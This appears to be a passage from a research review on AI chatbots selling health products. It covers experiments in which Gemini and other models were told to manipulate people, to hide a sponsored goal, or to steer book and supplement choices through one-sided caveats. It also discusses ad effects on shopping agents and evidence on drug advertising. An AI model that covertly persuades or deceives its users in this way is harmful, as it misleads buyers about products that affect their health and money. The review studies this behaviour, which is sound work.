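| Gave up bonus for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

When Gemini was told to manipulate, it changed more minds than the cards did. When it had a hidden goal but no such instruction, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the card group in asking for advice or spending the bonus.

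The spending result does not rule out that manipulation increases supplement sales. The manipulation group bought trials 1.3 percentage points more often than the card group, but with about 1,050 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly four points. For a company that sells to one visitor in ten, a rise of that size would increase sales by almost 40 percent.

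The ratios show how a chatbot compares with other promotion, because the comparison group read one-sided cards and nobody in the study read balanced information or nothing at all. The cards resembled the testimonials on an ordinary supplement page, so the comparison is useful for judging whether AI sellers need special rules. But it makes the chatbot look weak on supplements, where the cards were already persuasive. The cards strengthened 58% of beliefs about supplements and only 17% of beliefs about investments. Gemini, when told to manipulate, strengthened 59% of beliefs about supplements and 49% about investments. Its odds ratio was therefore 1.04 for supplements and 4.76 for investments.

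*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, states that the AI was least effective on health topics. That is true relative to the cards, but reviews from a made-up focus group swayed many people, so the finding does not show that people are hard to sway on health.

Participants also thought poorly of the health chatbot and found it repetitive. On a five-point scale, the hidden-goal group rated its knowledge at 2.78 and the manipulation group at 3.32, while every group in the other two arms rated their chatbot's knowledge above 4. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made its conversation dull.

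It is unknown whether manipulative tactics persuaded the people who changed supplements. Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to count those tactics, but only in the public policy arm, where they had checked that model's accuracy. In that arm, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Gemini may have used fear and guilt as often on people with poor sleep, or its health training may have made it use them less. It may also have argued more forcefully simply because nobody had told it to avoid deception.

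### The promoted eBook

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles, drawn from readers' lists of the best books of recent years. Software picked a random fifth of the books each person saw to be the sponsored ones, so someone with no bias would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

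Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
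| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference to sales of sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade shoppers increased those sales, and did so about equally with all five models. Telling it to hide its intent reduced its sales of sponsored books by about a third, though it still sold far more of them than the search page.

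The last column scores people on how many of the books they named as promoted were really sponsored. People who noticed no steering scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot sensed any bias, but those who did usually named the right books. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% sensed bias.

The labels made little difference. Salvi and colleagues warned that group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked each of those products as sponsored, but 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The drop was not statistically significant, and judging by the published margins of error, the real reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. The labelled version also ran in February, some weeks after the unlabelled one, so people were not randomly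 assigned between the two. The safest conclusion is that a label like those on shopping sites left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and no two groups differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues think the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because participants who had merely been talked into a book would have given it up. The similar rates would be stronger evidence for this if participants had cared more about the choice, but about two-thirds of them took the dollar over a book that cost $7.40 on average.

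Many of them may simply not have minded which book they got, and indifference would produce the same flat result as conviction.

Salvi and colleagues then told people the purpose of the experiment and which titles were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels throughout. It hardly changed among people who had used the search page.

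The chatbots praised the sponsored books almost every time, but heavy praise did not predict who would choose one. They also attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and a larger gap was the best predictor of a sponsored choice. The next best predictors were brief, flat descriptions of the unsponsored books, followed by explanations of how a sponsored book suited the reader's stated tastes. False claims were rare. The models chose their tactics in response to each reader, so these are associations, and some readers may have prompted both more hedging and more steering.

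This tactic would carry over easily to health products. A chatbot selling a compounded weight-loss drug could mention nausea every time the customer asks about the approved version and describe its own product as "gentle". Each warning about the rival might be accurate, so a company checking the chat for false statements could find none, but the customer would still get a lopsided comparison.

### Why the two results differ

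The most obvious difference is that the eBook chatbots were compared with neutral listings, while Gemini was compared with cards written to persuade. Gemini would probably have looked more effective against neutral descriptions of the supplements.

The studies also differed in what participants knew and preferred beforehand. People in the supplement study had read about both products and recorded a preference before the conversation began, so Gemini often had to change their minds. Most eBook readers had no favourite among thousands of titles and learned about the books from the chatbot. It described all five books on every search, so it could play down four rivals. Gemini had only one rival, which participants had already read about.

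The stakes may also matter. People have more reason to resist a sales pitch for a supplement than for a novel, because a supplement may have side effects. However, participants in both studies risked little money, and the supplement shoppers were choosing between imaginary products.

Model safeguards are the remaining possible explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was used in both experiments, and in the eBook study it persuaded about as well as the other four models, so it is able to sell. Its training on health topics may have made it more restrained. That would be somewhat reassuring for customers of a company that uses an unmodified commercial model, but much less so for customers of a company that has trained its own. No experiment has varied these four factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

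The eBook chatbots changed which book people picked but not how many would give up a dollar for it. Gemini likewise changed which supplement people preferred without clearly changing how many would pay for a trial. An AI seller may therefore be better at steering people who already intend to buy than at making people want to buy. That would matter most at a company with a wide product range, such as Hims & Hers, where a chatbot could move customers towards whichever product earns the most. A supplement brand with one product has to persuade people to buy at all, and neither experiment shows a chatbot doing that.

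### Facts or pressure

On political questions, a chatbot can persuade people with information alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about a policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation of two to six turns. The researchers had chosen issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, so the average effect across all issues would be smaller.

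The evidence that pressure changes minds is weaker. In the policy arm of the Google DeepMind study, telling the chatbot to manipulate people more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative tactics, but it did not change significantly more minds than giving the chatbot a hidden goal did. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These last two findings are also correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

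The eBook chatbots relied less on argument. They described sponsored books at greater length, with more confidence and in less analytical language than other books. That makes sense for novels, which people choose more by taste than by evidence. Supplements fall somewhere between products chosen by taste and products chosen by evidence. Whether a tablet helps people sleep is a question of fact, but an invented figure may persuade a buyer as well as a real one. Tuning a model for sales can lead it to invent claims, so customers who prefer facts have only limited protection.

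Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested disclosure. Telling people that they were talking with an AI made no difference (support still rose by 13.1 points), and nearly everyone had realized it anyway. Showing them the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue and its orders to hide its goal, cut the effect to 6.3 points. This helps explain why the eBook labels failed, since readers knew that some products were sponsored but not how the chatbot would try to sell them.

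An AI seller may now be more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked by text with either an AI or an expert human persuader, without being told which. The reviews that Schneier and his co-author cite found the two about equally persuasive. The newer result weakens the case for treating an AI seller like a good salesperson. However, it comes from political conversations, and a pharmacist or a sales agent who knows the product might do better on health.

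### Personal tailoring

The evidence that AI sellers sell more by adapting to each customer is mixed, though much of the case for placing new duties on them rests on this ability. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports that some experiments found messages matched to a person's personality or values worked better than generic ones, while other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic message. In conversations asking for charitable donations, changing a chatbot's emotional style affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently change whether they gave.

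*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments with donation appeals. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones. A seller with incomplete data about its customers therefore risks doing worse with a tailored appeal than with a generic one, and Meta's limits on health data make it harder to guess correctly.

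A chatbot can ask customers about themselves, so it has less need to guess. In the eBook study, the personalization that predicted choices came from what readers said about their tastes in conversation, and telling a reader that a novel resembles one she loved may be good advice. The worry in health selling is that chatbots will use other disclosures, such as a customer's shame about her weight or fear of an illness in the family. None of these experiments tested whether using such disclosures increases sales, so critics' concern about emotional targeting is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

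### Evidence from ordinary use

Field experiments test AI sellers on customers who can leave at any time, unlike laboratory participants, who are paid to finish the conversation. The largest field experiment from retail suggests that chatbots raise sales. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to study seven uses of AI on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%, and AI improvements to search and product descriptions added 2% to 3%. Most of the gains came from more people buying, and the value of each basket hardly changed.

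Shoppers without the chatbot had no live help, so part of the 16.3% may reflect the value of getting an answer. Fang and colleagues could not separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. They found no increase in returns and no fall in ratings, which is good evidence that buyers of ordinary goods were not worse off. It would be weaker evidence for a credence good such as a heart supplement, because buyers can't easily tell whether it works. New and inexperienced shoppers responded most, so telehealth customers who are new to treatment might respond strongly too.

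Hidden persuasion in a general chatbot looks much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open attempt to persuade a comparison group moved views by 0.49 points.

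The hidden version failed largely because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered it. An advertiser trying to slip a sleep supplement into general conversation would have the same problem. A telehealth company's AI seller would not, because anyone who opens the chat is there to talk about the product. It would be more like the open attempt, with the important difference that visitors aren't paid to stay.

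The trial closest to a health purchase involved no selling. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot to consult before seeing a doctor. The trial covered more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when discussing antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI developers' fear of legal liability.

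Patients' treatment changed in line with the advice. Access to the chatbot cut the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. If the chatbot affected only the patients who used it, the share of users who received a prescription fell by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17), a very large change for one conversation.

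The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. This may weaken the argument that clinicians protect patients from advertising, because a doctor who listens to patients also hears what a chatbot told them. Chen and colleagues' chatbot mostly discouraged medication, whereas a seller's would presumably encourage it. Companies might find it easier to sell blood tests than drugs this way, since the chatbot in this trial already favoured tests without being told to sell them.

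Health messages can also change beliefs without changing plans. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) showed 480 smokers either an anti-smoking message written by ChatGPT 3.5 or an unrelated text. The anti-smoking messages made people think the health risks were greater but did not significantly strengthen their intention to quit. Quitting is much harder than buying a bottle of tablets, and the model was old, so the study is only weak evidence about sales, but it shows the same gap between belief and action as the supplement experiment.

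No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a health company's customers to an AI seller or an ordinary sales page and then counted purchases. Companies such as Hims & Hers could run such a trial on their own websites in a few weeks, and some may already have done so privately.

### When software does the shopping

Some customers now ask an AI agent to compare products for them, which gives sellers a reason to advertise to the agent. Qiu and Mei cite research showing that agents respond less than people do to pictures and emotional appeals, and more to structured product data. An agent might therefore protect a customer from an emotional supplement advertisement, but it can be influenced in other ways. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag from the shopping platform made them much more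 likely to. The agents' choices also differed between models and changed when a developer updated a model. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) found in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* that sellers could steer some leading models' rankings, in tests that included supplements.

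## Whether advertising medical products helps or harms patients

Some of the people an AI seller persuades will be better off. Many people with high cholesterol or depression go untreated, and a sales pitch that gets them to a doctor helps them. Others will be persuaded to buy a drug or a scan they don't need. Almost all the research on which happens more often is about ordinary advertising, mostly on television and mostly for prescription drugs.

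### What doctors do when a patient asks

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent trained actors to see 152 family doctors and internists in California and New York State. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study but didn't know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits. In each of the 298 visits, the actor described either major depression or an adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood that follows a stressful event and that doctors don't usually treat with antidepressants. The actor was randomly assigned to ask for the antidepressant Paxil by name, ask about medication in general, or make no request.

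| Actor's request | Prescribed an antidepressant for major depression | Prescribed one for an adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

The study assigned requests at random, so the differences between the rows come from the requests and not from how ill the patients seemed. Only 56% of the depressed patients who made no request got what Kravitz and colleagues considered minimally acceptable care, meaning an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up visit within two weeks. The figure was 90% for those who asked for Paxil and 98% for those who asked about medication in general.

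When patients made a general request, doctors still prescribed about twice as often for depression as for an adjustment disorder. When patients asked for Paxil by name, doctors prescribed at almost the same rate for both, so naming a brand seems to have weakened their judgment about who needed treatment. Two-thirds of the adjustment disorder patients who asked for Paxil and got a drug were prescribed Paxil, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, Public Citizen's newsletter on medicines.

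Requests also changed the diagnosis. According to NIMH, the US government's mental health research institute, doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for 50% of the adjustment disorder patients who asked for medication and 18% of those who didn't. But the actors playing the patients also complained of wrist or back pain, and UCSF's *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (2006) reports that doctors treated that pain and took a full history whether or not the patient asked for a drug.

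The trial tested the effect of requests, and advertising is only one reason people make them. The actors never took the drugs, so the trial could not show whether the extra prescriptions would have helped.

### Separating advertising from demand

Companies advertise most where they expect a drug to sell, so places with more advertising would have more prescriptions even if the advertising did nothing. This bias can also make advertising look harmful. In the *Online Appendix* to a study of antidepressants, Shapiro, an economist at the University of Chicago, reports that drug commercials are correlated with more missed work, but calls the correlation spurious. Economists avoid this bias by looking for events that changed how much advertising people saw for reasons unrelated to their health.

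Sinkinson and Starc (2017), in *Ask Your Doctor?*, used the 2008 American elections to study advertising for statins, which lower cholesterol. Candidates bought thousands of television slots, which displaced drug commercials. Following the electoral calendar, viewers in Iowa and New Hampshire saw heavy political advertising in January, and viewers in Indiana and Pennsylvania saw it in May. Primary dates don't affect people's cholesterol, so a dip in statin sales during those weeks probably came from the missing commercials.

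The elections cut advertising for every brand at once, so Sinkinson and Starc needed another event to separate the effects of a brand's own commercials from those of its rivals' commercials. They used a pause in advertising for Lipitor, then the best-known statin. Pfizer stopped its Lipitor campaign in April 2008 after members of Congress and others called it misleading, and Crestor was the only statin advertised on television until August.

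*Promoting Wellness or Waste?* (Shapiro, 2022) compares neighbours on either side of the borders between television markets. They have much the same weather and job market, but their local stations show them different amounts of drug advertising.

*Prescription Drug Advertising and Drug Utilization* (Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood, 2023) uses a change in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, to study the effect of drug advertising. Medicare began covering outpatient prescription drugs in 2006, and drug companies then advertised more in areas with many older residents. Younger people in those areas saw the extra commercials but did not get the new insurance, so a rise in their prescriptions points to the advertising as the cause. Before 2006, advertising and drug use had followed the same trends in areas with older and younger populations. Afterwards, use rose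 little or not at all in drug classes that companies didn't advertise, which makes other explanations less likely.

| Study | Drugs | What changed the advertising | Effect of 10% more advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkinson and Starc | Statins | Election commercials took the airtime | 0.8% more revenue for the advertised brand |
| Shapiro | Antidepressants | Borders between television markets | 0.3% more new prescriptions |
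| Alpert and colleagues | Many heavily advertised drugs | Companies followed newly insured older viewers | 5.4% more prescriptions if measured by views, 2.3% if measured by spending |

All three designs show that advertising works, but their estimates of its effect differ in size. Alpert and colleagues think their estimates are larger partly because they studied a big, permanent increase in advertising, while an election removes commercials for only a few weeks, during which viewers may still remember the old ones.

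The findings are more consistent about who responds. New patients accounted for most of the effect in the statin study and about 70% of it in the Medicare study. These extra patients often got a drug other than the advertised brand. Sinkinson and Starc found that commercials for Lipitor and Crestor took customers from each other but raised sales of unadvertised statins, most of them cheap generics. Alpert and colleagues also found a net rise in generic use, probably because commercials send people to doctors who then prescribe a similar, cheaper drug.

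Sinkinson and Starc also estimated that without any statin commercials in 2008, about 636,500 fewer people would have started treatment. Based on outside estimates of how well statins work, those people would have had some 7,500 more heart attacks. Companies spent $135 million on the commercials, or about $212 for each new patient. Each new patient gained an estimated 0.22 quality-adjusted life years, where 1 equals a year in perfect health. The advertising therefore cost $964 per quality-adjusted life year gained, and drugs, visits and side effects added $5,667, for a total of $6,631. Health economists commonly value such a year at $75,000 or more.

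That calculation assumes that people who start a statin because of a commercial benefit as much as other patients do. They may benefit less, since Alpert and colleagues found that patients who started treatment because of advertising took their drugs less reliably than others. But the conclusion would hold even if each new patient cost the same and gained only a fifth as much, because the cost would still be about $33,000 per year gained.

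Shapiro's result for antidepressants is even more favourable. Ten percent more advertising added about $32 million in prescription costs and reduced absence from work by an amount worth about $770 million. Advertising had no measurable effect on side effects, prices or the use of generics. A benefit 24 times the cost is surprisingly large for so few extra prescriptions. In an earlier summary of the research, Shapiro (2018) warned that many other things affect absence and that the data had limited power to detect advertising's effect on it. Shapiro also couldn't count benefits and harms that don't appear in insurance or work records.

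The evidence is mixed on whether advertising helps existing patients keep taking their medicine. Alpert and colleagues found that it does, but Shapiro's earlier analysis found a very small drop in refills. Chicago Booth's *How Drug Ads Can Help Patients Get Access to Treatment* reports his suggestion that repeatedly hearing the side effects wears some patients down.

### Drugs that gained little or did harm

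Statins and antidepressants are favourable cases for advertising, because they have cheap generic versions and treat common illnesses that often go untreated. In *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising*, Law, Majumdar and Soumerai (2008) studied three other drugs in Canada, which largely bans commercials for prescription drugs. English-speaking Canadians see American commercials anyway, since about 30% of their television viewing is foreign. The figure is under 5% for French speakers, which makes those in Quebec a good comparison group.

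American campaigns for an arthritis drug and an allergy spray did not raise prescriptions in English-speaking Canada relative to Quebec. A campaign for tegaserod, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, immediately raised them by 42%, but the difference disappeared within two years even though the commercials continued. About 17 patients had to take tegaserod for one to notice any improvement, which may be why so many stopped. The drug later left the market in both countries over concerns about its effects on the heart.

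Vioxx, an arthritis drug, did far more damage. It was among the five most advertised brands in the early 2000s, according to *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because of heart risks. Companies tend to advertise a drug soon after launch, when doctors know least about its rarer risks. The studies of statins and antidepressants could not have detected that kind of harm.

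Critics also object that companies advertise drugs that improve little on existing treatments. Patel, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Frequently Marketed Using Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertising*, looked up how Canadian, French and German agencies had rated the added benefit of heavily advertised drugs. Of the 73 drugs with a rating, only 20 offered at least a moderate improvement, even using the most favourable rating for each. The other 53 accounted for $15.9 billion of the $22.3 billion that companies spent on television advertising for these drugs between 2015 and 2021. Doctors may prescribe a clearly better drug without prompting, which gives companies more reason to advertise the rest.

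A low-rated drug can still be useful. Varenicline, for example, has a low rating but helps people stop smoking. A smoker who sees a commercial for it and quits gains a great deal, even if another treatment would have worked as well. The ratings are better evidence that advertising wastes money than that it harms patients.

Even a misleading advertisement can leave patients better off. The Lipitor campaign that Pfizer stopped featured Robert Jarvik, an inventor of an artificial heart who was not a licensed cardiologist, but the drug worked. Many antidepressant commercials promoted the idea that depression comes from a shortage of serotonin. *Serotonin and Depression* explains that this idea had no good evidence, yet by Shapiro's figures, antidepressant advertising still did good on average. Patients were lucky that these drugs helped despite the misleading advertising, and buyers of an untested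 remedy can't count on that.

### Tests sold to healthy people

*Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on the promotion of tests. It analysed 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests that sellers promote to healthy people: full-body MRI scans, blood tests for many cancers at once, testosterone tests, gut bacteria tests and a hormone test that companies wrongly sell as a measure of fertility. The researchers chose tests that already worried experts, so the results don't describe medical tests in general.

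Nickel and colleagues found that 87% of the posts mentioned benefits and 15% mentioned harms. Only 6% cited scientific evidence. About two-thirds of the accounts had a visible financial interest, such as a discount code or a test to sell, and these accounts were much less likely to mention harms. The published totals and odds ratio imply that about 8% of their posts mentioned harms, compared with 28% of posts from other accounts. Posts about testosterone tests were the most one-sided, with 73% urging viewers to get tested and under 5% mentioning a harm. The study did not measure how many viewers then bought a test.

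Most of the harm these posts usually leave out comes from false alarms and overdiagnosis. A false alarm is a positive test result in someone who doesn't have the disease. Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have made the person ill.

Suppose 10,000 healthy people buy a blood test for cancer, and 100 of them (1%) have cancer. The test detects 60% of cancers and gives a false alarm to 1% of people without cancer. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any test.

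| Result | Has cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 99 | 159 |
| Negative | 40 | 9,801 | 9,841 |

Of the 159 people with a positive result, only 60 (38%) have cancer. The other 99 don't, but they face weeks of worry and probably scans and biopsies. Another 40 people have cancer but test negative, and the reassurance may lead some of them to ignore early symptoms.

If 20 of the 60 detected cancers grow too slowly ever to cause illness, surgery or drugs can only harm those 20 people. Counting the 99 false positives as well, 119 of the 159 positive results, or about three in four, cannot benefit the patient. The other 40 people gain only if early treatment works better than treatment after symptoms appear, and finding that out takes long trials. When Nickel and colleagues wrote, no trial had shown that the benefits of the multi-cancer blood tests outweighed the harms.

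The same test is much more useful to a doctor whose patients already have suspicious symptoms. If 10% of 10,000 such patients have cancer, the test finds 600 cases and gives 90 false alarms, so 87% of positive results are correct. Selling the test to healthy people makes its positive results far less reliable, even though the test itself is the same. The seller can also truthfully say that 99% of people without cancer get a negative result, and most customers will think this means a positive result is almost certainly right.

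Hofmann (2017) points out in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis* that even a doctor can't tell whether an individual patient has been overdiagnosed. Someone who has a harmless growth removed will probably believe that the test that found it saved her life, and may sincerely recommend it. A company that uses purchases and reviews to tune its advertising will therefore count some patients harmed by unnecessary treatment as successes.

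### Supplements

Some supplements help people, and others can harm them. Folic acid taken before and early in pregnancy lowers the risk of spina bifida, and iron tablets correct iron deficiency, but supplements containing beta-carotene raised smokers' risk of lung cancer in two large trials in the 1990s. It is much harder to find out which products advertising leads people to buy, and whether those buyers end up healthier.

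Researchers can study drug advertising because pharmacies and insurers record who received which drug and when, but a shop's record of a magnesium sale is rarely linked to the buyer's later medical history. The experiment described earlier, in which Gemini promoted invented supplements, measured preferences and small purchases, so it provides no evidence about health.

Advertising supplements is probably harder to justify than advertising drugs. A statin commercial does good mainly by sending people to a doctor, who can find out whether they need treatment. People can buy an advertised sleep supplement without seeing a doctor, so someone with undiagnosed sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops at night, may take tablets for months before seeing one. Most people who take a supplement for a deficiency they don't have lose only the price of the bottle. No one knows how often advertisements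 lead to serious harm.

### Untreated illness and unneeded treatment

Shapiro notes that only about half of people who have had depression or a related disorder have ever received professional treatment. In USC Schaeffer Center's *Assessing the Case Against Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (2025), Alpert and Sood argue that a ban on drug advertising would leave more such people without care. They accept that advertising causes some overuse but, like other defenders of drug advertising, argue that this is limited because a doctor, and usually an insurer, must agree to the treatment. They add that visits prompted by advertising sometimes lead to treatment without drugs.

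Requiring a doctor's prescription is an imperfect safeguard. Suppose a commercial leads 100 people with major depression and 100 people with an adjustment disorder to ask their doctors for Paxil. At the rates in Kravitz and colleagues' trial, doctors would write 22 more antidepressant prescriptions for the people with depression than if nobody had asked, and 45 more for the people with an adjustment disorder. Two-thirds of the extra prescriptions would go to people who probably don't need one. If all 200 had asked about medication in general instead, about two-fifths of the extra prescriptions would go to such people.

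Patients can also put pressure on doctors by leaving. In a 2020 survey that Public Citizen cites in its petition, 23% of 1,744 adults said they would probably change clinicians if they didn't get the brand they asked for. Cochrane's *Pharmaceutical company marketing negatively influences prescribing*, an October 2026 summary from the organization best known for reviewing medical evidence, reports that drug companies' payments, gifts and free meals also lead doctors to prescribe less appropriately and at greater cost.

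Advertising seems to do more good than harm when an illness is common and often untreated and the drug has a long safety record. The case for advertising is much weaker for a new drug that relieves a mild complaint, because many of the people it attracts have little to gain and nobody yet knows the risks. No study has added up the effects across all advertised drugs. Alpert and colleagues come closest to covering them all, but they measured prescriptions rather than health.

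### What carries over to AI sellers

The finding that advertising brings in new patients probably applies to AI sellers that promote established drugs. But much of the benefit in the television studies came from visits to the doctor, who could prescribe a drug other than the one advertised. In the simulated ban on statin commercials, most of the lost treatment involved unadvertised drugs. Telehealth customers see only what the company sells, so those who would have done well on a cheap generic may never hear of it.

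Telehealth sellers also screen patients less closely than an ordinary doctor would. In the second half of 2025, Yale researchers used one invented patient to apply to 49 websites selling GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide. According to AJMC's *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight* (2026), 45 sites issued a prescription, usually within a day and in two cases within five minutes. Only 13 of the 49 required a video visit, and three required a call. Barely half asked about eating disorders, which an appetite-suppressing drug can hide or worsen. One site reversed a clinician's refusal after the patient asked for a refund.

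The invented patient in George Washington University's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* (2026) was a 28-year-old man with a body mass index of 35, high blood pressure and prediabetes. He qualified for the drug, so the high approval rate doesn't show that the sites prescribe to people who shouldn't have it. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to repeat Kravitz and colleagues' design and also send patients with a weak case for treatment. The results do show that a customer can go from seeing an advertisement to receiving the drug with very little scrutiny.

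Replacing the clinician with software would not necessarily improve the screening. In the test that Shryock reports, AI models answering 33 cases written by physicians favoured a drug after seeing a labelled advertisement for it. A telehealth company might get the same bias if its AI model could see the company's promotional material while assessing customers.

The comparison is weaker still for unapproved products. Sinkinson and Starc could calculate the value of statin advertising because large trials had measured what statins do. No such trials exist for most compounded weight-loss drugs. Pharmacy Times' *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight, Secret Shopper Study Finds* (2026) reports that 60% of the compounded prescriptions in the Yale study included an added ingredient such as vitamin B12. By late May 2026 the FDA had received more than 1,700 reports of adverse events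 after use of compounded semaglutide or tirzepatide. These reports don't prove that the drugs caused the events, and no one can calculate a rate from them without a count of users.

There is undertreatment here as well. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, notes that many patients use compounded versions because they can't afford the brand-name drug or their insurance won't cover it. *After the Prescription* (Zucker 2026) reports that telehealth companies have helped millions of people lose weight and improve their health, but that some patients lose muscle or develop vitamin and mineral deficiencies because the companies don't always advise them on diet and exercise. An AI seller that gave this advice after the sale could do a lot of good.

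Tailoring advertisements to individuals could help or harm patients. Television reaches everyone in an area, including people who don't know they are ill, but online sellers choose their audience. *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Pay-Per-Click Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* (Eisenkraft Klein, Zenone and Kesselheim, 2025) describes how drug companies bid on search terms and aim advertisements by people's online behaviour. A man with untreated high blood pressure may never search for it, while a healthy woman who reads about cancer every night is a much better prospect for a company selling scans, so software that predicts purchases will favour her. An AI seller could instead ask about symptoms and turn away people who don't need the product, but tuning a system on sales doesn't train it to do that.

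Tailoring could also affect what patients say to their doctors. An AI seller could coach a customer on how to describe her symptoms and which drug to name. A manufacturer would prefer that she ask for its brand. In Kravitz and colleagues' study, when patients made that type of request, doctors prescribed about as often to those who probably didn't need treatment as to those who did.

The largest difference between AI sellers and television commercials may be in which customers they add. Drug commercials did most of their good by bringing in untreated people, while competition between brands for existing patients added little to anyone's health. In the eBook and supplement experiments, chatbots seemed better at influencing which product buyers chose than at persuading more people to buy. If that holds for medicines, the strongest argument for drug advertising, that it reaches untreated people,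 will apply less to AI sellers than to television.

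## Whether labels, warnings and platform rules protect buyers

Some protections apply at the moment of sale, before any regulator learns of it. Sellers must give certain warnings and disclosures, platforms refuse some advertisements, and customers can ask questions that make them harder to steer. Most of the evidence on how well these protections work comes from studies of medical advice, eBooks and flights, and little comes from people buying medical products.

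### Warnings and disclaimers

A 2023 FDA rule requires television drug commercials to present the main risks in speech and text at the same time. In an FDA study supporting the rule, viewers who got the risks in both forms remembered more of them. But a viewer who remembers that a drug can cause nausea may still not know whether nausea affects one patient in three or one in a hundred.

The few experiments on the FDA disclaimer on dietary supplements, mostly small and from the 2000s, tended to find that it barely changed how safe or effective people thought a product was. A buyer who reads it learns that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, but not whether anyone else has.

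The closest evidence on warnings inside a chat is a survey about medical advice that involved no selling. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about complaints ranging from heartburn to chest pain. An AI tool wrote the answers. Ten were accurate and five were not, seven carried a disclaimer, and about half sounded tentative. Participants rated each answer and said whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

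People often spotted bad advice, but in 23% of their judgments of the inaccurate answers, they agreed that the advice was accurate. They did worst on a headache with disturbed vision, where more than a third accepted the chatbot's explanation of eye strain or dehydration. Cautious wording didn't help much either, because participants tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when it said "probably". An AI seller could therefore hedge every claim about a sleep supplement and still sound confident to buyers.

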